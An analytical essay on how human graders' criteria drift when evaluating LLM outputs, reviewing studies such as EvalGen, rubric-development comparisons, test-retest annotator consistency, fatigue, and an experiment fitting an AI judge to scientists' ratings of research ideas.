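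The researchers compare their participants to teachers, who often change a grading rubric as they notice common errors in students' work. The comparison fits the drift well, but it doesn't support the idea that criteria never settle, because a teacher has a finite pile of papers. When she reaches the end, she can regrade the early ones with the final rubric, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that people who grade outputs should do the same. A support bot's graders can regrade a validation set, but the bot will keep writing new replies after they finish.

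Courts are a better comparison for the stronger claim, because new cases keep testing the law. One developer said people "know a bad output when they see it", echoing Justice Potter Stewart on obscenity in a 1964 Supreme Court case. The researchers cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued that such judgments are not necessarily irrational, and that judges should feel able to give their best answer for now and keep thinking.

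Even so, most legal disputes don't raise new questions about what the law means, partly because judges follow precedent. P8 did something similar by trying to grade consistently. If criteria are unsettled only in the way that law is, a few hard cases stay open, but an AI judge could still agree with people about nearly everything else. If people keep changing their verdicts on ordinary outputs, checking an AI judge becomes much harder. The EvalGen study doesn't show which is the case, because the researchers didn't measure how many verdicts changed. They also ask whether a "ground truth" set of labels exists at all, a larger question that other researchers answer differently.

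### Nine volunteers, one task and forty minutes

The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but weak evidence of how common it is. Even in a random sample, five out of nine developers would be compatible with a true share from 21% to 86% (the exact 95% confidence interval). This sample wasn't random, because the developers had answered a post about checking automatic graders, and many had probably already run into problems doing that.

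The researchers also supplied the task, and most of the developers first saw it a few minutes before they started grading. Someone who had worked on a product for months would already have made many of these decisions. Most participants also started with GPT-4's criteria and may have accepted some without much thought. If GPT-4 suggested the proper-noun criterion, P2 and P8 may have been working out their opinion for the first time when they moved from "all" to "most". Their early grades would be just as out of date either way, but people who write their own criteria carefully might have this problem less often.

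Other features of the study probably hid some of the drift. Participants had no time for many rounds of revision. A developer who wanted to add a criterion while grading had to wait for all the checks to finish, move past the report card and start the process again. Only three people went back to refine their criteria, although more than half said they would have liked to with more time, so some changes of mind probably never led to changes in the criteria. They might not have shown up in the grades either. Participants gave each whole output a single thumbs up or thumbs down, so a new view about hashtags might not change the grade of an output that was already bad for another reason.

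The most serious gap is that the researchers reported how many people changed their criteria, but not how many criteria or grades each person changed. Unlike Kulesza and colleagues, they didn't ask anyone to grade the same items again after a break. They also had no comparison group, and people who spent 40 minutes discussing the task without grading anything might have revised their criteria too. The evidence that grading caused the changes comes mostly from what developers did and said as they graded. It is fairly strong where someone changed a rule because they saw a particular kind of output, as P2 and P8 did.

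### What later interview studies found

Later studies, also small, have mostly seen the same thing. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners who were using an AI judge to compare news headlines written by different models. The practitioners wanted several rounds to refine their criteria, and one struggled because he had to define them before he could see any headlines.

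In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 exchanges from a hospital chatbot that collects patients' information. The participants started with criteria they expected to need, then added some and redefined others as they read. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people added and refined criteria after reading outputs, but raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

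People working on real products give similar accounts. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had trouble defining what to measure or what counts as good. One said she didn't know what good looked like before a release. Another built a list of quality markers by asking himself what he liked or disliked about particular outputs. These interviews are better evidence that people form criteria by reading outputs than that they abandon criteria they already had.

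Two studies from 2026 suggest that criteria can become fairly stable. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Teaching experts reviewed the team's draft criteria and compared the chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores. At that stage they made only minor edits, clarifying the wording and adjusting the scales, and they made no major changes after trying the chatbot themselves. One reason was that they couldn't immediately see how an edit would affect the judge's scores, so they might have changed more with a tool that showed this.

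In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which shares three authors with the EvalGen study, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues first watched 12 practitioners discover criteria bit by bit. One practitioner wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, a scoring tool in which a language model compares records in pairs and gives reasons for its preferences. Attune turns those reasons into a list of criteria, so people don't have to write one from scratch.

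Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and education tried it for 35 to 40 minutes each. All of them added or deleted a few criteria, mostly near the start, and rarely returned to the list. They may have settled on good criteria quickly or trusted a list that looked sensible.

They spent most of the remaining time changing how the criteria affected the scores. One told Attune to give less importance to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Much of this was correcting the tool, and Chopra and colleagues don't separate these corrections from cases in which experts changed their own minds. But one expert scoring essays described a shift in harshness that a stable list of criteria wouldn't reveal. Without a rubric, or with one somebody else had written in advance, the expert said, it was easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays.

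## Criteria written before and after reading the outputs

Most developers in the EvalGen study began with criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, so nobody knows which ones they would have written before reading anything. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (final version 2026), Annalisa Szymanski and four co-authors had people write criteria from a prompt alone, then showed them three outputs and asked them to refine the criteria or add new ones.

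The participants were five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users. Five of the lay users had received advice on nutrition, and the other five had received help with their studies. Each person worked through three scenarios in one field. In nutrition, someone who wants to eat less sugar asks whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal is a good choice, a woman with Crohn's disease asks what she should eat, and a 230-pound man asks about diets for losing weight. In math, students ask for a hint on an equation, feedback on a wrong solution, and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

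People spent about ten minutes on each prompt and another fifteen on the outputs, which came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They marked the passages each criterion applied to, but did not have to pass or fail any output. The study therefore records changes in the written criteria, but could easily miss reinterpretation of existing criteria, the other form of drift in the EvalGen study. Five language models also wrote and revised criteria for the same scenarios.

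### How many criteria each group wrote

Adding up the study's averages for each topic gives these totals per person, or per model, over all three scenarios:

| Group | Field | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Nutrition | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Experts | Math | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users | Nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Lay users | Math | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Language models | Nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
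| Language models | Math | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The last column counts only criteria that people added or refined after reading, so a criterion that a dietitian left unchanged appears only under "before". The average dietitian's final list could therefore have had anywhere from about 26 criteria, if she reworded every original one, to 48, if everything she wrote later was an addition. The study's first version, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (2024), reports that people rarely changed their initial criteria and mostly added new ones on the same themes, which suggests a total closer to 48.

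The researchers describe the counts in the two phases as similar, which is fair for the experts, but the lay users' count in nutrition fell by more than a quarter and the language models' count in math by almost a third. In the first version, lay users in nutrition wrote about 21 criteria in each phase. The groups were also small, so the fall may not mean much.

### What people added

Before reading the outputs, the experts based their criteria on professional knowledge. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimums for protein and fiber, and math teachers named the solution methods that a good answer should explain. Lay users cared more about cost, plain language and layout.

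After reading the outputs, both groups added criteria for what was missing or wrong. One dietitian read a hedged statement about sugar and wrote that the output should say "high", not "likely high", when a serving has more than 20% of the recommended daily amount. A teacher wanted hints to stop after the first step. A lay user asked for a specific calorie threshold in the weight-loss advice.

The experts also began to care about presentation. Before reading the outputs, dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they averaged 4.2 each. Their criteria about follow-up questions fell from 2.6 each to 0.6. The researchers suggest that some topics became less common because concrete outputs may have narrowed people's attention. A simpler explanation is that a dietitian who had already written that the chatbot should ask how much weight the man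 wants to lose had no reason to write it again.

### Convergence on what the outputs contained

The researchers also found that the three groups' criteria became more alike after they read the outputs, because all three groups wrote criteria about features of those outputs. One output opened by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to open with a verdict. Another output solved a quadratic equation step by step, and both a teacher and a language model then added criteria requiring a similar approach.

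The pattern is clearest in the criteria about formatting. Math teachers wrote none before reading the outputs and an average of 1.8 each afterwards. Lay users went from 1.0 to 1.6, and language models from none to 0.8. Lay users wanted headings and bullet points from the start, while the other two groups added criteria for them only after seeing outputs that used them.

The lists could drift and still converge because everyone read the same three outputs. Reading them drew each person's attention to things she had not considered, which changed her list, and since these were the same things for everyone, the lists became more alike. The researchers cite a model of belief change in which people who receive the same evidence tend to shift in similar directions. If that is what happened, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dietitian, a lay user and a language model who all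 ask for bullet points after reading bulleted answers have not reached that view independently. They might have agreed on something else if the answers had been in plain paragraphs.

They also agreed more about which features mattered than about how an answer should handle them. One teacher wrote that an answer should not describe what the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula under the square root) does, while another wanted its implications included. One language model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. Unlike the people, the language models did not add criteria for missing or faulty content. They were 2024 models working from one short instruction, so newer models or better prompts might produce such criteria.

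The evidence for convergence consists mainly of matching examples, and counts of criteria by topic show less convergence. In nutrition, the cosine similarity between the mix of topics in experts' criteria and in lay users' criteria rose from 0.83 to 0.87 after reading, but the similarity between experts and language models fell from 0.88 to 0.78. In math, the similarity between any two groups changed by no more than about 0.01. This check is rough because two criteria on the same topic can conflict, but it suggests that the groups converged on particular features rather than on a shared standard.

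### A new requirement or a reaction to three outputs

A criterion that somebody adds after reading the outputs may be a real requirement she had not thought of, or a reaction to these three outputs that will not apply to others. The researchers compare such reactions to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data.

People have requirements that they fail to write down. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of 28. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 items but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. On average, students had left out four of their ten most important items, and 71% had left out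 at least one of their top five.

A dietitian who adds a criterion after reading the outputs may therefore have cared about it for years. But a sensible-looking item on a list is easy to tick, and some students may have been reacting to the list much as graders react to outputs.

The wording of a criterion often doesn't show whether it is a reaction to the outputs or something people would reasonably want anyway. In the study's first version, some lay users added criteria about staying hydrated after outputs mentioned it, and so did the language model, which looks like a reaction. But hydration is also a reasonable thing to want, since dietitians in the final version averaged 0.6 criteria about it before they had read the outputs.

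A criterion can also state a real requirement too narrowly, so that it fits only the outputs the grader has read. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers call potentially harmful, a dietitian added a criterion excluding both. Her concern would apply to any weight-loss advice, but the criterion covers only those two diets. An AI judge that followed it literally would pass an output that recommended drinking only juice for a week.

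To limit such reactions, the researchers recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, as teachers often write a rubric before marking, and then check outputs for gaps if there is time. They have not tested this workflow. Writing criteria first also has a drawback, at least for language models. According to *RubricHub* (2026), criteria that a model generates from the query alone are often generic or unrelated to real outputs. Its method therefore shows the model a response first, and pools criteria from several models to avoid a narrow standard. *RubricCraft* (2026) instead derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at a task. This should catch many faults, but probably not those that all the attempts share.

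### Testing criteria on fresh outputs

New outputs could help separate real requirements from reactions to the original sample. Researchers could collect 100 new outputs for similar prompts and ask dietitians who had not seen the original three to rate each one good or bad. Somebody else would check the same outputs against the criteria. The dietitians should reject outputs that break a criterion more often than outputs that meet it if the criterion is a real requirement, and about as often if it only fits the original sample.

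Suppose the head of support at the online shop had added two rules after reading her ten replies. One is her rule against asking for information the customer has already given. The other is that replies should end with a link to the returns page, because reply ten did and she liked it. A colleague who knows neither rule then grades 100 fresh replies, with these invented results:

| | Replies | Colleague calls bad |
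|---|---|---|
| Asks for information already given | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Does not ask for it | 88 | 22 (25%) |
| No link at the end | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Link at the end | 40 | 12 (30%) |

The first rule seems to matter to someone who did not write it, and the rule about the link looks like a reaction to reply ten. The head of support could not do this grading herself because she would probably reject replies for breaking her own rules.

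But her colleague might overlook a repeated question, as she did in reply two, and a real requirement would then seem unimportant. Some faults are so rare that 100 replies might not contain any. In both cases, researchers could edit a good reply to break one rule without changing anything else, point out the difference, and ask which version is better.

*Rubricon* (2026) applies similar checks to criteria generated by language models, testing each criterion on example responses from a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion that every response meets does not help separate them, and one that the weaker model's responses meet more often may be measuring the wrong thing. This works well for ranking responses, but it would make a rule against dangerous diets seem useless if none of the examples recommended one.

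*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) examines whether a response's score under generated criteria changes in the same way as its score under an expert's criteria. In its case study, responses that met all the generated criteria often did not score higher on the expert's. Criteria can therefore fit the examples well and still be a poor target for improving a system.

Szymanski and her co-authors did not test their participants' criteria on fresh outputs, but their counts contain a hint that experts did not carry formatting preferences from one scenario to the next. The timings suggest that people finished each scenario before starting another, so the experts would have already read several chatbot answers by the second and third scenarios. Yet none of the ten experts wrote a formatting criterion, such as a request for bullet points, from a prompt alone in any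 scenario.

That suggests people wrote the formatting criteria mostly in reaction to the outputs they had read. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers had first asked what specific information an answer should include, which encourages people to think about content.

### More outputs or more time to think

The study also had no group that kept thinking about the prompt without seeing outputs. In the second phase, people saw three outputs, but they also got fifteen more minutes and a second request for criteria. The extra time or the second request could have produced some of the additions.

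Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people could list substantially more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were asked again, challenged to do better and warned that important ones were missing. In a preliminary survey, the researchers asked students why they had forgotten objectives when choosing a poster. Students said they had thought too little in about 36% of the usable answers, and too narrowly in 49%. Extra time might be enough for people who thought too little, but those who thought too narrowly might need to see something new, such as an output.

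Some of the additions clearly came from the outputs, such as the rule against "likely high", which someone would write only after reading an answer that hedged in that way. Others might have appeared anyway. In the first version of the study, an expert saw that the outputs did not list the cereal's allergens and added that an answer should. But the prompt itself asks about allergens, so she might have added this criterion without seeing the outputs if she had had another fifteen minutes.

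A comparison group would help separate the two causes. Its members would get the same fifteen minutes and the same request, plus a warning that their lists were incomplete, but no outputs. If they added almost as many criteria as the people who read outputs, and of the same kinds, most of the apparent drift would come from thinking for longer. Any kinds of criteria that only the readers added would be the most important to test on fresh outputs.

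## Why people rate the same item differently the second time

People contradict themselves even when they have no reason to change their minds. In one experiment on language tasks, people changed about a quarter of their labels when they labelled the same texts again two weeks later. A sceptic could therefore argue that much apparent criteria drift is just inconsistency. If so, when the head of support rereads her early labels and changes some, she may only be replacing old random errors with new ones.

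### How often people contradict themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers in the United States label the same items twice. Each person labeled 50 items for each of four tasks: deciding whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. Thirty people started and 16 finished both rounds. On average, the 16 kept 74.2% of their labels, from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for the reference task.

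The least consistent person kept 67.5% of their original ratings and the most consistent kept 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't explain the changes. If everyone were equally consistent and rated 200 items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three percentage points between people. The actual standard deviation was 4.3 points.

The result is a baseline for hard cases, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People would probably contradict themselves less on ordinary items. By comparison, the experts who labeled web pages twice kept 81.7% of their labels. Someone who was certain about half of the items and tossed a coin for the rest would keep 75%, so a large number of borderline items could explain the whole effect even if people's standards stayed fixed.

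If ambiguity explained why people changed their labels, they should have done so mostly on ambiguous items. To test this, two researchers sorted the items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The categories did not significantly predict how consistent people were or how much they agreed with each other (p = 0.26). But the two researchers often disagreed on how to sort the items, with a Cohen's kappa of at best 0.47, for the task about whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.02 for the task about reference. With categories that unreliable, the test could easily have missed a real link.

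People are inconsistent when they judge the same AI outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot answers to their own question, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%), though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their model of what users like.

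The raters were comparing two answers, so a new threshold for what counts as acceptable can't explain the reversals. A rater who became harsher about both answers should still prefer the same one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, the median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, to more than half of the similar cases they rated. But the cases weren't identical, and some may have deserved different scores, so this figure probably overstates how often people contradict themselves.

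### What makes a verdict change

A grader calls output x good on occasion t when

q(x, k_t) + ε_t ≥ τ_t

Here q is how good the output looks by the grader's criteria, k_t is what she knows about the output at the time, ε_t is random variation in her judgment, and τ_t is her acceptance threshold. If only ε_t differs between two occasions, she is being inconsistent. Criteria drift changes τ_t, or changes q when she adds a criterion. She may also learn something new about the output, which changes k_t but not her standard.

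It is hard to tell which of these happened from the share of verdicts that change. Suppose the head of support grades a large number of replies twice. A third of them look exactly at her threshold, a third look one standard deviation of ε better, and a third look one standard deviation worse. The table shows how many verdicts change if her threshold stays the same, and how many change if it rises by half a standard deviation before the second session. The last two columns break down the changes in the stricter case, assuming ε is normally distributed.

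| Replies | Changed, same threshold | Changed, stricter threshold | Good to bad | Bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the old threshold | 27% | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| Exactly on it | 50% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Worse than it | 27% | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| All | 34% | 36% | 25% | 11% |

She has become clearly stricter, but the share of changed verdicts has only risen from 34% to 36%. For replies exactly on her old threshold, the share stays at 50% however far the threshold moves, because her first verdict on them was equally likely to be good or bad. The direction of the changes is much more informative. If her threshold had stayed the same, 17% of her verdicts would have gone from good to bad and 17% from bad to good. Now that she is stricter, the figures are 25% and 11%. The symmetry test that Kulesza and colleagues used on the web pages detects this kind of imbalance.

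Tiredness or new information can also make labels change mostly in one direction, so it helps to know when the changes happened. This takes at least three sessions. If the variation is random, any two sessions should differ by about the same amount. But if the head of support labels the replies three times and changes her standard between the first and second sessions, her second and third sets of labels should agree with each other more than either agrees with the first.

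The length of the gap between ratings is a weaker clue to why they differ. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found that people became less consistent as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. Standards that change with time would have this effect, but so would memory, because people asked again after a few minutes may remember their first rating and look more consistent than they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated pairs of AI responses saw some pairs again only after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, which should make the earlier ratings harder to recall.

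Short notes giving the reasons for labels help most when several causes would produce the same pattern, because they can show whether the head of support made a mistake or applied a new rule. She should write them as she labels, because if she explains a label a month later, she may be guessing.

### Two annotators and 80 repeated sentences

Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* marked uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate. When each relabeled 80 uses, the first kept 61 labels (76%) and the second kept 67 (84%). The first annotator was about as inconsistent as the crowd workers.

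Most of the changes had little to do with what annoyed the annotators. 11 of the first annotator's 19 changes and 11 of the second's 13 were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

The repeats showed no drift, but they could have missed it because the researchers had divided the sentences into two batches and put each of the 80 repeats in the same batch as its original. The second annotator objected to more of the 2026 examples in the second batch. If that annotator became stricter between the batches, each repeat was still judged by the same standard as its original, with 40 pairs labeled before the change and 40 after. An annotator could therefore have given all 80 repeats their original labels and still have become stricter. To catch this, the researchers could have repeated some sentences from the first batch in the second. Items that are rated again at intervals, unchanged, are called anchor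 items.

The second annotator's rate may not have shifted. When the researchers tested whether it rose over the whole sequence of labels, they got p = 0.07.

The first annotator's own account is also inconclusive. This annotator felt that the construction became more annoying with every encounter, but the rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. On the other hand, the annotator found none of 143 examples from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second. The rate for 2026 papers was also higher in a separate set labeled later (17.9%, against 11.5% before). The feeling may have been partly right, but a general impression of having changed is weaker evidence than a reason given for a particular label.

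The researchers also point to earlier experiments in which people widened a category when examples of it became rare. An annotator who meets few annoying sentences might start to object to milder ones. The mix of items would then have caused a real change in the annotator's standard, even if the annotator hadn't noticed a new fault. This explanation doesn't fit the second annotator well, though, because the second batch had a larger share of 2026 papers, where annoying uses were more common.

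### Practice

People may also label differently the second time because they have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues about attempts to influence teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. For each dialogue, they chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery. They labeled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then relabeled the first 30 from scratch.

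On average, people kept 65% of the technique labels the second time. The total hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, which hid a clear shift between techniques. People used "Liking" 25% less often and "Labeling" 46% more often, and the most common substitution was "Labeling" for "Liking". The researchers think people were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones.

The written definitions stayed the same throughout. If the later labels fit those definitions better, people corrected early mistakes with practice, without changing their standard. If the definitions allowed both readings, people settled on one as they worked, which is the second form of criteria drift in the EvalGen study. The numbers alone don't show which happened, and both may have.

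People also became more certain of their answers and faster, with the average time per dialogue falling from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. The ten experts went from listing an average of 2.28 possible consequences of giving in to the influence per dialogue to 3.27, while the non-experts' average barely changed.

Markiewicz and colleagues report that language models learned more from the later labels, which they take as evidence that those labels were better. Given 30 labeled dialogues as examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the early ones, on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. However, the labels used to score the model came from the same annotators' middle two weeks. The researchers had held a session to answer the annotators' questions after the first week, so the early labels came before it, while the later labels and the test labels came after it. The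 later labels may have done better partly because they followed the same conventions as the test labels.

A second look can improve labels even without weeks of practice, because it gives people a chance to catch slips. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement between annotators on a rating task, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.819 to 0.892 on a second pass. But the second pass included people revising somebody else's answers as well as their own, so some of the rise may come from people going along with existing answers.

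### Fatigue

Fatigue is easiest to study where the right answer is known. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. People's idea of a truck is unlikely to change during the session, so a drop in accuracy probably comes from mistakes rather than changed criteria. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's accuracy on the first 100 photographs with their accuracy on the last 100. It fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 people.

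Those 18 are only 0.7% of the workers. A worker with a steady accuracy of 95%, about the average here, would show a fall this large by chance less than once in a thousand sessions, so chance probably accounts for only a few of the 18. The number of workers who improved by more than ten points would be a useful comparison, but Mou and colleagues count only the falls.

Half of the 18 failed the dataset's attention checks. Some of those were close to guessing for most of the session, probably because they had stopped trying or had never tried. Another person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. One who passed the checks dropped to about 15% accuracy around photographs 100 to 120 and then recovered completely.

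If a person's grading recovers after a rest, that suggests they were tired, because a new criterion should still hold the next morning. If the head of support grades more strictly late on Friday, she can regrade a few of those replies on Monday. If her verdicts return to her earlier standard, she was probably just tired.

Fatigue may also push errors in one direction. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms were more common later. If the same thing happened between two sessions with the same scans, the radiologists would label more of them suspicious in the second, even if their idea of a suspicious scan hadn't changed.

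### Chatbot answers rated again two days later

Sometimes people revise a rating because they have learned more about the output. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues studied this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) using BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer when they get it and again after a related event. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might rate it again when a booking confirmation arrives.

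Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and people rated 71 of these twice, 44 hours apart on average. BITE asked for the second rating when the person had an email open that was on the same topic as the conversation and shared enough words with it. The open email is a rough sign that the person had acted on the answer, but the researchers do not treat it as proof.

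| Rating | Raised | Lowered | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most of the changes were unfavorable, since a higher score for harmfulness is worse. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't mention any correction for testing five ratings. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five p-values would still fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01, and the result for trust doesn't meet that limit. The researchers reasonably call their findings exploratory.

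The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratings before calculating the p-value for clarity, and only four people's averages went down. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and a common approximate form of it gives 0.068 when only four values change and all of them fall. If 29 independent ratings had fallen and none had risen, the chance of such a one-sided result would be less than one in 100 million. Averaging makes sense because one person's ratings aren't independent of each other, but it means that the results depend on very few people.

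The second request may itself have caused some revisions. It showed people the original conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which suggests they might want to. The study had no comparison group that rated answers again without a related event. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome had been obvious.

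Interviews give a better idea of why people changed their ratings, and the researchers describe three kinds of revision. In an outcome-driven revision, a person changes a rating after trying the advice and seeing how it turns out. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, had to look up the confusing parts on YouTube, and ended up with less food than she expected. She hadn't rated that conversation in BITE, but her experience shows how a person can think less of an answer after using it.

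A verification-driven revision follows a check against another source. Another participant had confidently told her colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described to her. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. She had presumably wanted a correct description, so only her knowledge had changed, not her standard. A team that finds this kind of error in its validation set should correct the label, but has no reason to rewrite its criteria.

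The third kind, context reconstruction, depends on people remembering or rereading what they asked, which parts of the answer they used, and what happened next. The participant who tried the recipe said the repeated questions made her notice how often the chatbot agreed with her. She decided to take its praise less seriously, and became more critical of supportive answers in general. This is much closer to criteria drift, because she had started to mark answers down for something she used to accept, without having discovered a mistake in any particular answer.

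## Scientists, a repeated research idea and a judge fitted to their first ratings

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) of Duke University fitted an AI judge to scientists' first ratings of research ideas, used it to choose new ideas, and asked the same scientists for a second round of ratings. They concluded that the gains from fitting the judge were transient, because the gains disappeared once the analysis allowed for a change in the scientists' standards, but the results support a narrower conclusion.

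### Two rounds of ratings

The participants were 63 active researchers from six Duke departments, including biomedical engineering, computer science and sociology. In each of two rounds, or waves, they rated seven short research ideas in random order. A language model wrote six of them. The seventh came from a human-written paper and was the same in both waves, so it served as an anchor item. The median gap between the waves was 23 days.

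Each person's anchor item came from a published paper close to their own research but by someone else. A language model rewrote it in the same format as the other six items so that it wouldn't stand out. Members of a professor's research group rated the same ideas as the professor.

Participants gave each idea an overall quality score from 0 to 10. They also rated it on eight dimensions:

- originality
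- paradigm relatedness (how far it departs from accepted concepts and methods)
- acceptability (whether it breaks social, legal or political norms)
- implementability
- applicability to the stated problem
- effectiveness
- implicational explicitness (how clearly it links an action to a result)
- clarity

The last two dimensions had three-point scales and the others had four-point scales. In each of two waves, 63 people gave nine ratings to each of seven ideas, for a total of 7,938 ratings. Another 32 people answered the first survey but not the second.

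### How the researchers fitted the judge

A language model first wrote a pool of 100 ideas for each participant. For each idea, it combined the participant's recent work with a highly cited paper, half the time from the same department and half the time from another. An AI judge then scored every idea on the eight dimensions, following the same instructions as the scientists and using related papers that it found in a literature search. From there, the researchers went through four steps:

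1. For the first wave, they set the weights of the dimensions themselves. Originality and paradigm relatedness counted for 25% each, effectiveness for 15%, implementability and applicability for 10% each, and the other three for 5% each. Each participant received the three best same-department ideas and the three best cross-department ideas by this score.
2. After the first wave, they took the ratings of 41 faculty members and fitted a straight line for each dimension, which converted the judge's score into the rating a person would probably give. If the judge was usually half a point too generous about clarity, for example, the line would correct for that.
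3. They used ridge regression to predict overall quality from the eight converted scores. This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which stops a small dataset from producing extreme ones. They chose the size of the penalty by testing on 20% of the data.
4. For the second wave, they rescored the pool with the new weights and again picked three ideas of each kind.

The fitting changed how the researchers converted and combined the judge's scores, but not the instructions the judge followed. It also changed only about half of the selection, since on average 2.78 of a participant's six AI-generated ideas were the same in both waves.

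On the 20% of ratings kept for testing, the fitted judge had a prediction error of 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all eight dimensions equally. Much of that improvement probably came from putting the predictions on the right scale. The dimension scores only go up to 3 or 4, while overall quality goes up to 10, so an unconverted combination can be far from people's scores even if it ranks the ideas correctly.

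Correlation isn't affected by this problem, and it improved much less. For the first-wave ideas, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores rose from 0.193 before fitting to 0.320 after. The share of the variation in people's scores that the judge accounted for (the square of the correlation) rose from about 4% to about 10%.

A judge choosing six ideas from 100 has to get the order right, especially near the top. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that a judge of research proposals can do well on average scores and still be poor at this. One AI judge in that study ordered 80.5% of pairs the same way as a human panel, close to the 83.1% for individual reviewers. But it picked the panel's favorite proposal only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the reviewers.

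### How consistent the scientists were

Zhang and colleagues measured test–retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that would remain if people made no random errors, as Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*:

ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

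The ICC would be 1 if everyone repeated their first rating exactly, and about 0 if the second ratings were unrelated to the first. If everyone raised their score by two points, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the version of the ICC used here counts such a shift as disagreement.

The ICC for the overall quality of the anchor items was 0.586. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical random error in one rating, was 1.585 points, so the error variance was 1.585² ≈ 2.51. The true variance works out at about 3.56, and its share of the total variance is 3.56 / (3.56 + 2.51) ≈ 0.586.

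Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate, but advise judging reliability by the confidence interval rather than the single figure. With 63 people, the approximate 95% interval is 0.40 to 0.73, so the scientists' reliability was poor to moderate.

An error of 1.585 points is large on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so random inconsistency alone would often change one person's rating by two or three points. A change has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points before random error becomes an unlikely explanation. Even a change from 4 in the first wave to 8 in the second is weak evidence that a scientist's standard has changed.

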